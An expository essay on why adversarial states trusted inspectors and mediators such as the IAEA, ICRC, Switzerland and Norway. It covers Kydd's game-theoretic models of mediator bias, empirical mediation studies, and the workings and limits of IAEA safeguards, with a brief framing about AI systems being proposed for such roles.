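# What made human inspectors and mediators trusted by adversaries, and which of it an AI system could have

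## Who the inspectors and mediators were, and what trusting them meant

In international politics, an intermediary is a third party that works between adversaries by inspecting, carrying messages, hosting talks or mediating. The adversaries are usually states, or a state and an armed group fighting it. The intermediary may be an international agency, a humanitarian organisation or another government. An inspectorate is a body that checks on site whether a state is keeping an agreement. A mediator takes part in the talks and may propose terms, while a facilitator brings the sides together and supports the talks but leaves the terms to them.

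A government that does not believe its rival has no obvious reason to believe a stranger, and has some reason to suspect that the stranger works for the rival. Nuclear inspection almost failed at the start for this reason. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would take charge of every stage of atomic energy and send inspectors into the member states. *An Overview of the Evolution, Operation and Status of Nuclear Safeguards* (Persbo, Mayo and Peterson, 2005) attributes the plan's failure to Soviet mistrust of Western intentions.

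The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, met the same suspicion. India and the Soviet Union opposed its first inspection procedures in 1961, and many governments resented the idea that foreigners, perhaps from hostile states, would inspect their most sensitive technology. In 1963 the Soviet Union reversed its position and said it had always supported nuclear safeguards. The Cold War lasted for decades more, so warmer relations between the rivals cannot fully explain the change.

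### Four intermediaries and one exception

The IAEA promotes civil nuclear energy and applies safeguards, the measures for checking that nuclear material does not go into weapons. In 2024 it applied them for 190 states, and its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, by the IAEA's own count. Under its Statute, the IAEA applies safeguards at the request of the parties to an arrangement or of the state itself. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 later obliged treaty members without nuclear weapons to accept them.

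The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was founded in 1863. It visits prisoners, carries messages between separated families and escorts people across front lines. Its mandate stems from the Geneva Conventions of 1949, but it can visit prisoners only if whoever holds them lets it in. The ICRC reports that it never stopped pressing for access to all places of detention in Syria from the start of the armed conflict there.

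Switzerland helps adversaries stay in contact, for example by carrying messages or hosting talks. Diplomats call this kind of help from a third state "good offices". One form is the protecting power mandate, under which Switzerland represents one state's interests in another after the two have broken off relations. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland takes on protecting power mandate for Mexico and Ecuador* (2024) lists seven such mandates. The best known is for the United States in Iran, which Switzerland has held since 1980. Switzerland acts only if all parties to the conflict agree.

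Norway has worked on conflicts in more than 40 countries and processes since about 1990, according to *The core of Norwegian peace and conflict diplomacy*, a chapter of a 2025 Norwegian government white paper. The most famous case is the secret talks that led to the 1993 accord between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. Norwegian diplomats may carry messages, run a back channel (a secret line of communication outside the official negotiation), host formal talks or assist a process that someone else leads. The process and its result belong to the parties, so it goes only as far as they are willing to take it.

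The exception is the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which had no third party. The United States and the Soviet Union created it on 21 December 1972 to handle compliance questions under their first strategic arms agreements, chiefly the treaty limiting missile defences. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), a short fact sheet, describes a commissioner and a deputy from each government meeting privately in Geneva at least twice a year. Each commissioner kept his own government fully informed. By July 1974 the two sides had agreed detailed procedures for dismantling and replacing weapons, and they went on to discuss each other's doubts about compliance. The SCC is a useful comparison for the other four because it shows how much of this work two adversaries can do without having to trust an outsider.

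### What an intermediary does, and what a party fears from it

An intermediary may have to establish facts, keep secrets, carry messages and propose terms, but few do all four. The IAEA mostly establishes facts. Switzerland, as a protecting power, mostly carries messages. The ICRC also carries messages, and it learns a great deal about prisons that it does not publish. Norway keeps secrets and carries messages, and sometimes comes close to proposing terms; its government concedes that formal facilitation "may border on mediation".

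These jobs can conflict. When IAEA inspectors find that a state has broken its undertakings, the IAEA's Statute requires them to tell the Director General, who must tell the Board of Governors, which must tell all the members and the UN Security Council. The ICRC raises allegations of abuse confidentially with the party concerned. A single body could hardly promise to handle the same fact in both ways. So a reputation earned in one job may be of little use in another, or even count against the body that has it.

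A party that lets an intermediary in has four things to fear: error, bias, leaks and capture. An inspector might misread a sample, or a messenger might garble an offer. A biased intermediary has leanings of its own, which affect what it looks for and how it describes what it finds. Capture is worse than bias, because a captured intermediary serves the other side, whatever its own staff would prefer.

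The IAEA's 1956 Statute seems to have been written with all four in mind. It calls for staff of the highest technical competence, to guard against error. To guard against bias, it calls for recruitment on as wide a geographical basis as possible and gives the inspected state a right to be consulted before the agency designates inspectors. Staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information learned on duty. They also may not seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. These clauses may not always hold in practice, but they are a fair record of what worried the governments that signed.

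How much each fear matters depends on the job. A messenger's private sympathies do little harm if he delivers the text complete, but one leak could end his usefulness. Bias tends to matter more than leaks in a mediator, who can tilt the terms themselves. The SCC removed the risks of bias and capture by having no outsider at all. Error and leaks remained possible, and the commission's rules kept its proceedings private.

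### Trust, liking, neutrality and impartiality

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what more it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes what they agree on, which is that people who trust someone rely on that person to be competent and willing to do a certain thing, and accept some vulnerability if the person fails to do it. Trust is also usually limited to particular things. A state might trust the IAEA to weigh its uranium but not trust it with its centrifuge designs.

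For dealings between adversaries, the most workable definition of trust is a thin one, reliance on someone despite a possible loss. Annette Baier, whose work shaped much of the philosophical debate, would think this too thin. She held that a person who trusts counts on the other's goodwill and so can be betrayed, while someone who merely relies on a thing, such as an alarm clock, can only be disappointed when it fails. Her critics answer that people often trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, which seems closer to how governments behave. Baier's definition would also nearly settle, by definition alone, whether anyone could trust a machine, and that question should stay open at the start.

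Even under the thin definition, trusting someone means taking a real risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, past a certain point, the more one party monitors and constrains another, the less it trusts that party. The IAEA's Statute allows a state to have its own officials accompany the inspectors. A government that uses this right is relying partly on the inspectors and partly on those officials.

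Trust in inspectors and mediators has more to do with their neutrality and impartiality than with whether the parties like them. Governments admitted IAEA inspectors whose presence they resented. Neutrality means not taking sides in the conflict, while impartiality means applying the same standard to every party, whatever the findings. An inspectorate that reports ten breaches by one state and none by its rival may have been impartial, but the first state will probably still feel that the inspectors have sided with its rival. An inspector can also have no stake in a quarrel and yet inspect one side more carelessly than the other.

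The ICRC claims both qualities and defends neutrality on practical grounds. Its *Access beyond front lines* explains that because the ICRC does not publicly judge who is right, warring parties keep talking to it and give it access that others don't get. It adds that being neutral "doesn't always work".

Norway claims only to be impartial. It took part in founding NATO, and it promotes democracy and human rights in peace talks even when the parties resist. "Impartiality does not mean neutrality," the white paper states. The government explains impartiality as not taking sides in a conflict, and the neutrality it disclaims is neutrality about values, so its usage differs slightly from the definitions above. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Hallmarks of Norway’s peace and conflict resolution efforts* cites Afghanistan as a place where Norway was both a party to the conflict and an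 impartial facilitator. The Norwegian government also writes that it has facilitated talks where the parties knew that Norway was not impartial but had confidence in its skill anyway. This is a government describing its own appeal, and the parties might describe it differently. But if the description is even roughly right, parties can rely on an intermediary's skill and discretion while discounting its sympathies.

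### How trust can be observed

A government's trust in an inspector can't be observed directly, so the evidence has to come from its conduct. Access is the easiest kind of evidence to count. The ICRC's *Annual Report 2025 Overview* records 1,437 visits to 557 places of detention, which held 678,337 people. Many authorities clearly let the ICRC in, but a party can grant access for reasons other than trust. Before the NPT, as Persbo and colleagues point out, safeguards applied almost entirely because the suppliers of nuclear material insisted on them, so a buyer may have admitted inspectors simply to get a reactor. Access can also be partial. The IAEA (2025) reported that Iran had admitted inspectors to almost all the facilities untouched by that year's military attacks, but that the agency had verified nothing at the damaged ones.

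Acceptance of an unwelcome finding is better evidence, because the party gives something up by accepting it, but it is much harder to measure. In 2025 the ICRC raised concerns about the protection of people with the responsible parties in 84% of the contexts where it operated, and it counts 80% of these approaches as positively received. This is the ICRC's own count, though, and a positive reception may mean only that the party listened politely.

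When a party has seen an intermediary at work and asks for it again, that also suggests some trust, or at least that the party didn't find it intolerable. In December 2018 the warring parties in Yemen agreed to give the ICRC a role in detainee transfers, and it moved around a thousand detainees in 2020 and a similar number in 2023. The United States has kept Switzerland as its representative in Iran for more than four decades. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs regards any such mandate as always a sign of trust built up over years. That is probably too strong, since a state that has just closed its embassy may not have many candidates to choose from. The end of a mandate is just as ambiguous. According to the Norwegian government's *Norway’s engagement in peace processes since 1993*, Norway led the mission monitoring Sri Lanka's ceasefire until the Sri Lankan government withdrew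 from the agreement in 2008. A government that has given up on a ceasefire has no use for even good monitors.

Keating and Ruzicka, in *Trusting relationships in international politics*, object to this way of looking for trust. They consider cooperation, trusting words and the calculated acceptance of vulnerability all inadequate as indicators, and would look instead at whether a party hedges, that is, insures itself against being let down. A state that accepts inspectors at its rival's plant but still watches the plant with its own satellites has hedged, and on their approach its trust would look doubtful.

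The objection is a good one. It suggests treating trust as a matter of degree and giving most weight to cases where the party had no good substitute for the intermediary, though the other evidence still has some value. Prisoners of war are perhaps the clearest case, because a government has few other ways of learning how the enemy treats its captured soldiers. The ICRC has visited thousands of prisoners on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine since 2022.

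### Seven possible sources of trust

Seven main factors may have made such reliance possible. A limited mandate sets written bounds on what the intermediary may ask, see, say and decide. A track record is the intermediary's past conduct and findings, as far as the parties could check them. Reciprocity means that each side submits to what it demands of the other and can answer a breach in kind. Confidentiality and neutral standing are what the ICRC and Switzerland advertise most. Personal rapport belongs to individual negotiators more than to institutions. Accountability is the power of others to correct, punish or remove the intermediary. No body had all seven in equal measure. For example, the SCC had reciprocity but no neutral standing, and Norway does not have Swiss-style neutrality.

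Knowing which qualities made adversaries trust human inspectors and mediators matters more than it used to, because writers now propose AI systems for these roles and as messengers. A government deciding whether to admit such a system would have the same four fears as it would about a human inspector: that it might be wrong, be biased, leak information, or be controlled by the other side.

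## When a third party's word can be believed

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that neutrality, which mediators usually offer as a reason to trust them, makes them harder to believe when they tell a party "your opponent will fight unless you give way". Most mediators give this warning at some point, and a party that believes it may make the concession that prevents a war.

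In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri, Argentina's ruler, that without a settlement the British would fight and the United States would support them. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight," but they did. In June 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević. The Russians told Milošević to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's latest proposals.

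Kydd thinks the difference was whose side the messenger was on. Haig admitted that he sympathized with the British, so he had a reason to say they would fight even if he doubted it. Russia leaned toward Serbia and had no reason to frighten Serbia into conceding more than necessary. Kydd also cites Andrew Stigler, who disputes this account of the Serbian case and doubts that Russia was still on Serbia's side or that the invasion threat mattered much.

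### Kydd's model

Kydd treats the mediator's message as cheap talk, the economists' term for a message that costs nothing to send and affects the outcome only if it changes what someone does. In the model, side A would rather keep the status quo than fight, while side B might prefer to fight. B knows its own cost of war, but A knows only the range of possible costs. The mediator has an indication of whether B's cost is high or low, and this indication is right more often than not. A knows that the mediator has this information but not what it is. The mediator speaks to A, A proposes a division of what is in dispute, and B accepts or fights.

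A can't learn by asking whether B is willing to fight, because an unwilling B gains just as much as a willing one from saying yes. Asking through a mediator doesn't help, since B would bluff to the mediator too. Kydd therefore assumes that the mediator learns about B in some other way, such as from its own intelligence services.

If the sides agree, the mediator's payoff is βx, where x is A's share. If they fight, it is βp − c, where p is A's chance of winning and c is the mediator's loss from war. The number β measures the mediator's bias, which favors A when β is positive and B when it is negative. Kydd calls the mediator unbiased when β is zero, meaning that it doesn't care who gets what and only wants to avoid a war.

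A will believe the mediator only if the mediator has reason to tell the truth whatever it has learned. An unbiased mediator that thinks B will fight will say so, because A will then offer more and war becomes less likely. But if the mediator thinks B will back down, saying so makes A bolder and war more likely, so it would rather lie and say that B will fight. A can work this out, so it disregards the warning whether or not the mediator is telling the truth.

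The mediator must be somewhat biased toward A to be believed. In Kydd's solution, the minimum bias is proportional to c, so a mediator that dreads war more must favor A more to stay honest. The bias also has a maximum, because a mediator that wanted a large share for A even more than A did would hide bad news and encourage A to demand that share.

### A worked example

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. A can demand either 50, which B always accepts, or 80. War leaves A with 20. There is a 30% chance that B is resolved, in which case it refuses 80 and fights. If B is unresolved, there is only a 10% chance that it refuses 80.

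Without further information, A expects B to refuse 80 with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. Demanding 80 is worth 0.63 × 80 + 0.37 × 20 = 57.8 to A. This is more than a guaranteed 50, so A demands 80, and the risk of war is 37%.

Suppose a mediator knows which kind of B A is facing and cares only about preventing war. If A believed the mediator when it called B "resolved", A would demand 50 and there would be no war. The mediator would therefore say "resolved" whichever kind B was, so A would learn nothing and the risk of war would stay at 37%. An AI mediator built only to prevent war would have the same problem. A mediator that leaned toward B would also always say "resolved", which was Haig's difficulty.

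A mediator that shares A's payoffs instead tells A the truth in both cases, so A can believe it. When B is resolved, the mediator says so because A does better with 50 than with a war. When B is unresolved, it says that too, because demanding 80 is then worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 to A. The risk of war falls to 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%, and A's expected payoff is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 74 = 66.8.

The mediator does not have to share A's interests completely. Suppose it values each unit that A gets at b and loses 30 if there is a war. When B is unresolved, telling the truth gets A 24 more units on average but adds a 10% chance of war, an expected loss of 3 for the mediator. The mediator will tell the truth if 24b is more than 3, so it needs to value A's gains only a little more than an eighth as much as A does.

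Honest mediation can also make war more likely. If the chance that B is resolved were 50%, demanding 80 would be worth only 47 to A, so without advice A would demand 50. An honest mediator would tell A half the time that B was unresolved, A would then demand 80, and the risk of war would rise from zero to 5%. Kydd found a range of cases like this in the 2002 draft of *Which Side Are You On?*. He thought mediators would seldom meet them, because a party already prepared to concede a lot has less need of mediation.

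B may accept a mediator that leans toward A, even when it could refuse. The draft adds a stage at which either side can veto the mediator. A resolved B has reason to want a mediator that A will believe. An unresolved B would rather keep the mediator out, but if only unresolved parties refused, refusing would reveal that B was unresolved. So both kinds accept, provided that people take a refusal as a sign of weakness. If they took it as a sign of strength, the unresolved would refuse too. On this reasoning, NATO did well to seek a mediator close to Serbia, since Serbia would not have believed anyone else.

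### A mediator with a future to protect

Kydd's mediator in the 2003 model acts once and has no attachment to honesty for its own sake. A mediator that wants more work has another reason to tell the truth. Kydd's *The Honest Broker* (2005) gives the condition under which this reason is strong enough. Honesty holds if, for every lie the mediator might tell,

gain from the lie now ≤ (P − P′) × δ × V

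Here P is the chance of being hired again after telling the truth in this case, and P′ is the chance after the lie. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the mediator gives to the next job compared with this one. The value of an honest career from the next job onward is V = v/(1 − δq), where v is the average payoff from an honest job and q is the average chance that an honest mediator keeps its position.

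For example, suppose v is 10 and δ and q are both 0.9, which makes V about 52.6. If a lie gains the mediator 8 and cuts its chance of being hired again by 10 percentage points, it would lose only about 4.7 in future work, so it lies. If the same lie cuts the chance by 30 points, it would lose about 14.2, so it stays honest.

Kydd derived the condition for a mediator that vouches for people, where a lie can come to light because the person betrays the other side. A false warning that B will fight is much harder to catch, because if A gives way and B accepts, nobody finds out whether B would have accepted less. P′ is then no lower than P, and the right-hand side of the condition is zero or negative. In the worked example, an honest mediator runs a greater risk of war than one that always says "resolved", because one time in ten B fights after the honest mediator has truthfully called it unresolved,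 while the other mediator never has a war as long as A believes it.

A party could instead look for a pattern across disputes. An honest mediator in the example would say "resolved" in about three disputes out of ten, so one that said it in all ten would look suspicious. Real disputes are probably too few and too different for this check to be easy.

A long career in mediation also matters less to some mediators than to others. Kydd contrasts President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who stood to gain enormously from a settlement and was unlikely to get another such chance, with states that specialise in mediation, such as the Scandinavian countries. A reputation built through such specialisation could make up for a limited bias, which may be why any bias Norway had in the Oslo talks didn't rule it out as a mediator.

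### Vouching for both sides

Mediators also have to persuade each side that the other will keep its promises. In the 2005 model, each side chooses to cooperate or defect. Some sides would cooperate if they expected the other to, and others would exploit a partner that cooperated. The mediator knows something about both sides and privately tells each whether the other is trustworthy.

In a single round, both sides can believe the mediator only if it would rather see no deal than see either side exploit the other. A mediator that only wants cooperation vouches for everyone, so again neither side can rely on its word. Bias helped in the earlier model but does harm here. A mediator that favours A will be honest with A about B, because it does not want B to cheat A, but B can't believe what it says about A, because it would be content for A to cheat B.

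According to Kydd, the right attitude comes from preferring compromise. A mediator that prefers the proposed deal to victory for either side has no stake in either side's cheating. In the published version, Kydd (2006) adds that the mediator must not be too averse to conflict, or it would again say anything to prevent a war. Senator George Mitchell, who mediated in Northern Ireland, assured the parties that his only interest was to be helpful. Kydd observes that if this meant he had no view on the issues, it would have made him less believable when vouching for others.

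### Bias, dislike of war and honesty

The political scientist Robert Rauchhaus, in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006), built a model close to Kydd's first one and concluded that impartial mediators will generally do better than biased ones. Much of his disagreement with Kydd comes from their definitions. Kydd's unbiased mediator does not care which settlement the parties reach, while Rauchhaus's impartial mediator prefers an outcome somewhere between the two settlements under discussion. Using a third model, Alastair Smith and Allan Stam found that biased mediators are not credible about the two sides' military power, but the mediators in their model have no dislike of war, so they did not test the kind Kydd had in mind.

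For a mediator with no reputation at stake, the results of Kydd and Rauchhaus fit together like this:

| What the mediator wants | Does A believe "B will fight"? | Who believes it when it vouches for the other side? |
|---|---|---|
| Only to prevent war | No | Neither side |
| A good outcome for A, and no war | Yes, within limits | A only |
| A good outcome for B, and no war | No | B only |
| A compromise, without dreading war too much | It can, in Rauchhaus's model | Both sides can |

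The top row is the most certain, since Kydd, Rauchhaus, and Smith and Stam all find that a mediator that cares only about peace is ineffective. The bottom row is less certain than it looks, because a mediator that prefers something between the two settlements may or may not be believable. In the worked example, a mediator whose ideal share for A was 68 would be closer to the 80 settlement than to the 50, and so could honestly tell A that B was unresolved. A mediator whose ideal was 60 would be closer to 50 and would always want to say "resolved", so A could not believe it.

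All these results concern what one side privately knows or intends. Kydd suggests in a 2002 draft that an unbiased expert could be honest when both sides are unsure about the same outside facts, such as the likely effects of an agreement. An inspector's measurements partly fit this case, although the inspected state often knows the answer. An inspector that cared only about preventing war might still be tempted to play down a violation.

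### What the data show

The statistical evidence that mediation helps is fairly consistent. Kydd cites William Dixon's study of 640 disputes between states since the Second World War, in which mediation and communication were associated with less escalation and more peaceful settlements. In Barbara Walter's study of civil wars, governments and rebels were 39% more likely to bargain successfully when a mediator was involved.

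The evidence on bias is mixed. Christopher Gelpi found that in crises between 1918 and 1988 mediated by state leaders, a challenger allied to the mediator did worse. This fits Kydd's prediction that a biased mediator gets its own friend to concede. But many of these mediators were great powers, as Kydd acknowledges, and may have used rewards and threats. Patrick Regan found that conflicts with neutral outside interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones, though he studied third-party intervention in general. Jacob Bercovitch and Allison Houston analysed 364 mediation efforts since 1945 and found that mediators from the same bloc as the parties tended to succeed more often. That could reflect bias, but they stress the continuing relationship, which fits the argument about reputation at least as well.

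Rauchhaus tested his own model on SHERFACS, a dataset that divides each dispute into phases, which shows whether fighting began or stopped after a third party stepped in. He separated light mediation, such as good offices and conciliation, from heavier kinds and from coercion, court rulings and other methods. Mediation aimed at reducing the parties' uncertainty about each other outperformed the other methods, including coercive ones, and impartial mediators generally outperformed biased ones. The dataset rates bias on a five-point scale, based on visible aid to one side, public statements and past relations. These ratings measure how close the mediator is to each side, which is not quite the same as which settlement it would prefer.

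Selection is a problem for all such comparisons, because parties choose their mediators, who also choose which wars to mediate. If allies step in mainly when their own interests are at stake, and outsiders mainly when the parties are already tired of fighting, the outsiders will look more effective than they are. The opposite pattern would make allies look too effective. Rauchhaus found that court rulings were associated with more fighting, and he suspects a similar selection effect, since states may turn to a court only when war is already close.

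Isak Svensson's work on civil wars suggests that it also matters which side the mediator favours. Andrés Salamanca, in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (2023), reports that Svensson found statistical evidence that mediators biased toward the government were effective, while those biased toward the rebels had no significant effect. Unlike Kydd's explanation, Svensson's concerns the terms of the settlement and whether they last. A biased mediator will make sure the parties keep the provisions that favour its own side, whereas an impartial one has trouble offering credible security guarantees.

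### Mediators bound by a rule

Salamanca objects to Kydd's assumption that the mediator already knows how resolved B is. He argues that Haig presumably learned of Britain's determination by talking to the British government. In Salamanca's own model, the mediator learns from private meetings with the informed side and then passes on a deliberately blurred version. It follows a rule that both sides know and that it cannot break. The blurring makes it safer for the informed side to be candid. Because the rule guarantees honesty, the mediator's bias makes no difference in most cases. Bias matters when the two sides' interests are far apart but the informed side is unlikely to gain by lying. A mediator that favours the informed side then protects it by revealing nothing, so only a mediator that favours the other side is useful. This matches Svensson's finding if the rebels are the informed side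 and the government has to decide what to offer.

Binding a mediator to a rule is difficult, however, because a mediator that wants peace will be tempted to break the rule when following it leads to war. In a related model by Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani, the mediator must sometimes walk away after a party claims to be strong, even though war follows, because otherwise weak parties would claim to be strong too.

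*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) removed the temptation by using a computer. Pairs of participants negotiated over a shared resource, each knowing only their own strength. Some sent messages to each other, and others to a computer that followed the best available rule, which the experimenters had announced. Participants were significantly more honest with the computer and more willing to admit weakness, but they reached peaceful agreements no more often than those who talked directly. The best rule works by leaving a strong party unsure whether its opponent is also strong. Once even a few weak participants claim to be strong, a strong participant who is offered an equal split can do better by fighting. Most departures from the ideal strategy only slightly lowered the payoffs of the participants who made them, but together they cancelled the gain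 in peace.

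## Limited mandate: how the IAEA confined itself to questions it could measure

Participants in the laboratory experiment were more honest with a computer mediator whose rule they knew in advance. IAEA inspectors also follow rules that the inspected state has read beforehand. They routinely check whether the nuclear material a government has declared is still where it should be, which they can mostly do by counting and weighing. They leave others to judge whether the government wants a bomb.

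The IAEA's founders intended a broader mandate. Its Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for safeguarded material, and to anyone whose job involves it. Governments narrowed this access when they negotiated the detailed rules. The rules of 1965–68, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), covered only the particular facilities and materials that a state had placed under safeguards. After the NPT came into force, member states negotiated a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), for agreements covering all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use. Diplomats usually call the template by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Every such comprehensive agreement since then has followed it.

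### An ordinary inspection

A state might store plutonium in 100 containers, with 2 kg in each. Under the IAEA's template agreement, the state first declares all its nuclear material in a list, which it sends soon after the agreement takes effect. It also describes the design of the store, though the IAEA may ask only for the minimum it needs. IAEA staff can study especially sensitive drawings on the state's premises and leave them there.

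The IAEA and the state then divide the country's facilities into "material balance areas", zones where they can measure everything that goes in or out. The state keeps accounts for each area and reports any change within 30 days of the end of the month. If the store began the year with 95 containers, received 12 and shipped 7, its books should show 100 containers and 200 kg.

Inspectors can't be at a facility all the time, so between visits they rely on seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container, and a camera records anyone moving one. Persbo and colleagues describe these devices as a back-up to the accounts. The IAEA can install them only where the state has agreed.

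Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting a plutonium store, and the notice includes their names. For less sensitive material they give a week's notice. They can make some visits unannounced, but they rarely did so before the 1990s. Routine inspections of a reactor or a sealed store are limited to 50 inspector-days a year. Inspectors may go only to the agreed "strategic points" and the records. They may not operate equipment or give orders to the staff, so they have to ask if they want a container moved.

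Once inside, inspectors compare the state's reports with the store's records, and the records with the containers. They can take their own measurements, take duplicate samples for analysis elsewhere, and watch the staff calibrate the instruments.

### How many containers to measure

Measuring all 100 containers would be slow, so inspectors choose some at random. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. Anyone who wanted that much and emptied whole containers would have to empty four. The number of containers to check is

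n = N(1 − β^(1/x))

where N is the number of containers, x is the number that must be missing to make up a significant quantity, and β is the accepted chance of missing the theft.

If inspectors check n of N containers, they miss a given emptied container with probability 1 − n/N, and they miss all x emptied containers with probability of about (1 − n/N)^x. Setting this approximation equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

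For the store, N is 100 and x is 4. If the IAEA accepts a 10% chance of missing the theft, β^(1/4) is about 0.562 and n is 43.8, so the inspectors check 44 containers. The exact chance of missing all four is 9.4%, given that inspectors never pick the same container twice. Accepting a 5% risk would mean checking 53 containers, and accepting a 50% risk would mean checking 16.

A careful thief might instead take 80 g from every container. Measuring any one of them could then expose the theft, but only with an instrument precise enough to detect a 4% shortfall. Inspectors therefore need to check many containers roughly and a few very accurately.

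Random selection also protects the state. Its officials can work out how many containers the inspectors will measure but not which ones, and they know that suspicion played no part in the choice.

### From the measurement to the Board

Some plants dissolve plutonium or grind it into powder, which leaves no separate items to count. Inspectors there compare the amount in the books with the amount they measure, and the difference is the "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal because no measurement is perfect. In a plant that handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% comes to 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. If 3 kg seemed to be missing from such a plant, inspectors could neither conclude that someone had taken it nor rule out the loss of a bomb's worth.

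The IAEA's template for safeguards agreements defines the technical conclusion as an amount of material unaccounted for, with its limits of accuracy. The aim of safeguards is to detect in good time the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or "for purposes unknown". Because the aim includes unknown purposes, inspectors don't have to show what the missing material was for, which would be difficult.

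The IAEA tells the state what it found and can ask for an explanation. If doubts remain, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board then considers whether the IAEA is unable to verify that there has been no diversion. This is a lower bar than proving that the state has diverted something, but the Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The Board may then report the matter to the UN Security Council. The state can take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but not such a finding.

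### Why governments could accept it

A government that admits inspectors under these rules has a good idea of what they will learn. One stated purpose of the 1965–68 rules was to let states "determine in advance" how the IAEA would apply safeguards. The NPT Briefing Book's text also bars the IAEA from asking a state to stop building or running a nuclear facility without an explicit decision by the Board.

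The state can also check the inspectors' work. If its laboratory and the IAEA's get different results from duplicate samples, both sides have a specific discrepancy to argue about. A disagreement about whether an official had seemed evasive would be much harder to settle.

The rules also protect states' secrets. The IAEA can't publish what it learns or pass it to other governments, though it may give specific information to its Board and to staff who need it. A state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that its treaties allow, as long as it promises not to make explosives with it. The state must tell the IAEA how much material is involved, but it doesn't need the IAEA's approval for the military activity or have to share classified details about it. While the arrangement lasts, inspectors can't check the promise on site.

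It is hard to know how much these limits contributed to states' consent, because many governments would have had to accept some form of inspection anyway to satisfy their suppliers or the NPT. States' reactions when the IAEA tried to make its inspections less predictable are better evidence. From the 1990s it moved away from applying the same criteria to every facility and began to plan inspections around an assessment of each state as a whole. Russia and several other governments objected in 2012. *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (2015), a chapter published by Vertic, a London group that studies verification, records their worries about the IAEA's legal authority, discrimination between states and the objectivity of the agency's judgements.

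The IAEA (2014) defended the change by saying that inspectors could pursue technical objectives "instead of mechanistically carrying out safeguards activities". That is probably a better way to find a hidden programme. But a government that fears biased inspectors may well prefer a fixed routine, because it leaves less room for the inspectors' opinions.

### Material that nobody declared

The sampling formula's obvious weakness is that N comes from the state's declaration. If the state keeps another 50 containers at a secret site, inspectors could measure all 100 in the declared store and find nothing wrong.

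In *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, Findlay (2021) quotes Rudolf Rometsch, the first head of the IAEA's safeguards department, recalling the conclusion from the 1970 negotiations that "looking for clandestine activities was out of the question". The system's designers worked on that basis. Roger Howsley, who worked for the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels, once told his director that he didn't understand the focus on declared material, because nobody would divert material they had declared. The director patted him on the head and said he would understand eventually.

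Yet INFCIRC/153 covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, a phrase that doesn't limit it to what the state has declared. The IAEA could also ask for a "special inspection" at additional locations if the state's information was inadequate. Staff avoided asking because they expected governments to object. Persbo and colleagues (2005) found that the IAEA had invoked this power only once, in North Korea in the early 1990s. A special inspection also requires consultation with the state, and if the state refuses access, the Board can do little except call on it to cooperate.

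The IAEA's mandate was narrower in practice than in law. Findlay's reasons include tight budgets, a growing number of facilities to inspect and a ban on using press reports or intelligence in safeguards decisions. Many inspectors were engineers, who found measuring material more satisfying than speculating about what a state might be hiding. There had also been no major violation to make anyone question this narrow approach. When the lawyer Laura Rockwood joined the IAEA in 1985, she was surprised to find that even its legal office assumed safeguards concerned only declared material.

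### What the Additional Protocol added

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while passing its annual inspections. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. It is meant to help inspectors judge whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct.

Under the protocol, the state must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice. They can also visit some places outside declared sites and take environmental samples, wiping surfaces for particles that would reveal undeclared work. The protocol's term for these extra visits is "complementary access". Where a visit might expose commercial or military secrets, the state can ask for "managed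 access", which lets it shield sensitive items as long as inspectors can still do their job.

The protocol also has limits, and Vertic reports that the IAEA's staff listed several of them in 2005. It gives inspectors no right to interview people, although the Statute mentions access to persons. It sets no deadlines for states to answer the IAEA's questions. During the negotiations, the IAEA's staff proposed that states also declare work on the weapons themselves, but governments left this out of the final text.

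Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, show how much states bargained over who would accept the new measures. Germany and Japan, which had no nuclear weapons, wanted the nuclear powers to take on parallel commitments. The United States offered to accept the whole protocol except where its national security was directly involved. Russia and China offered some reporting but no complementary access. The nuclear powers had less reason than others to accept inspection, since it was meant to catch states secretly acquiring weapons and they already had them openly. Still, even governments that wanted others to accept broader inspection were careful about what they accepted themselves.

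Joining an additional protocol is also voluntary. By October 2017, 148 countries had signed one, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Iran signed in December 2003, after the IAEA had confirmed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant. Iran hoped to avoid being reported to the Security Council, and it applied the protocol without ratifying it. It stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, as the Board moved to report it anyway.

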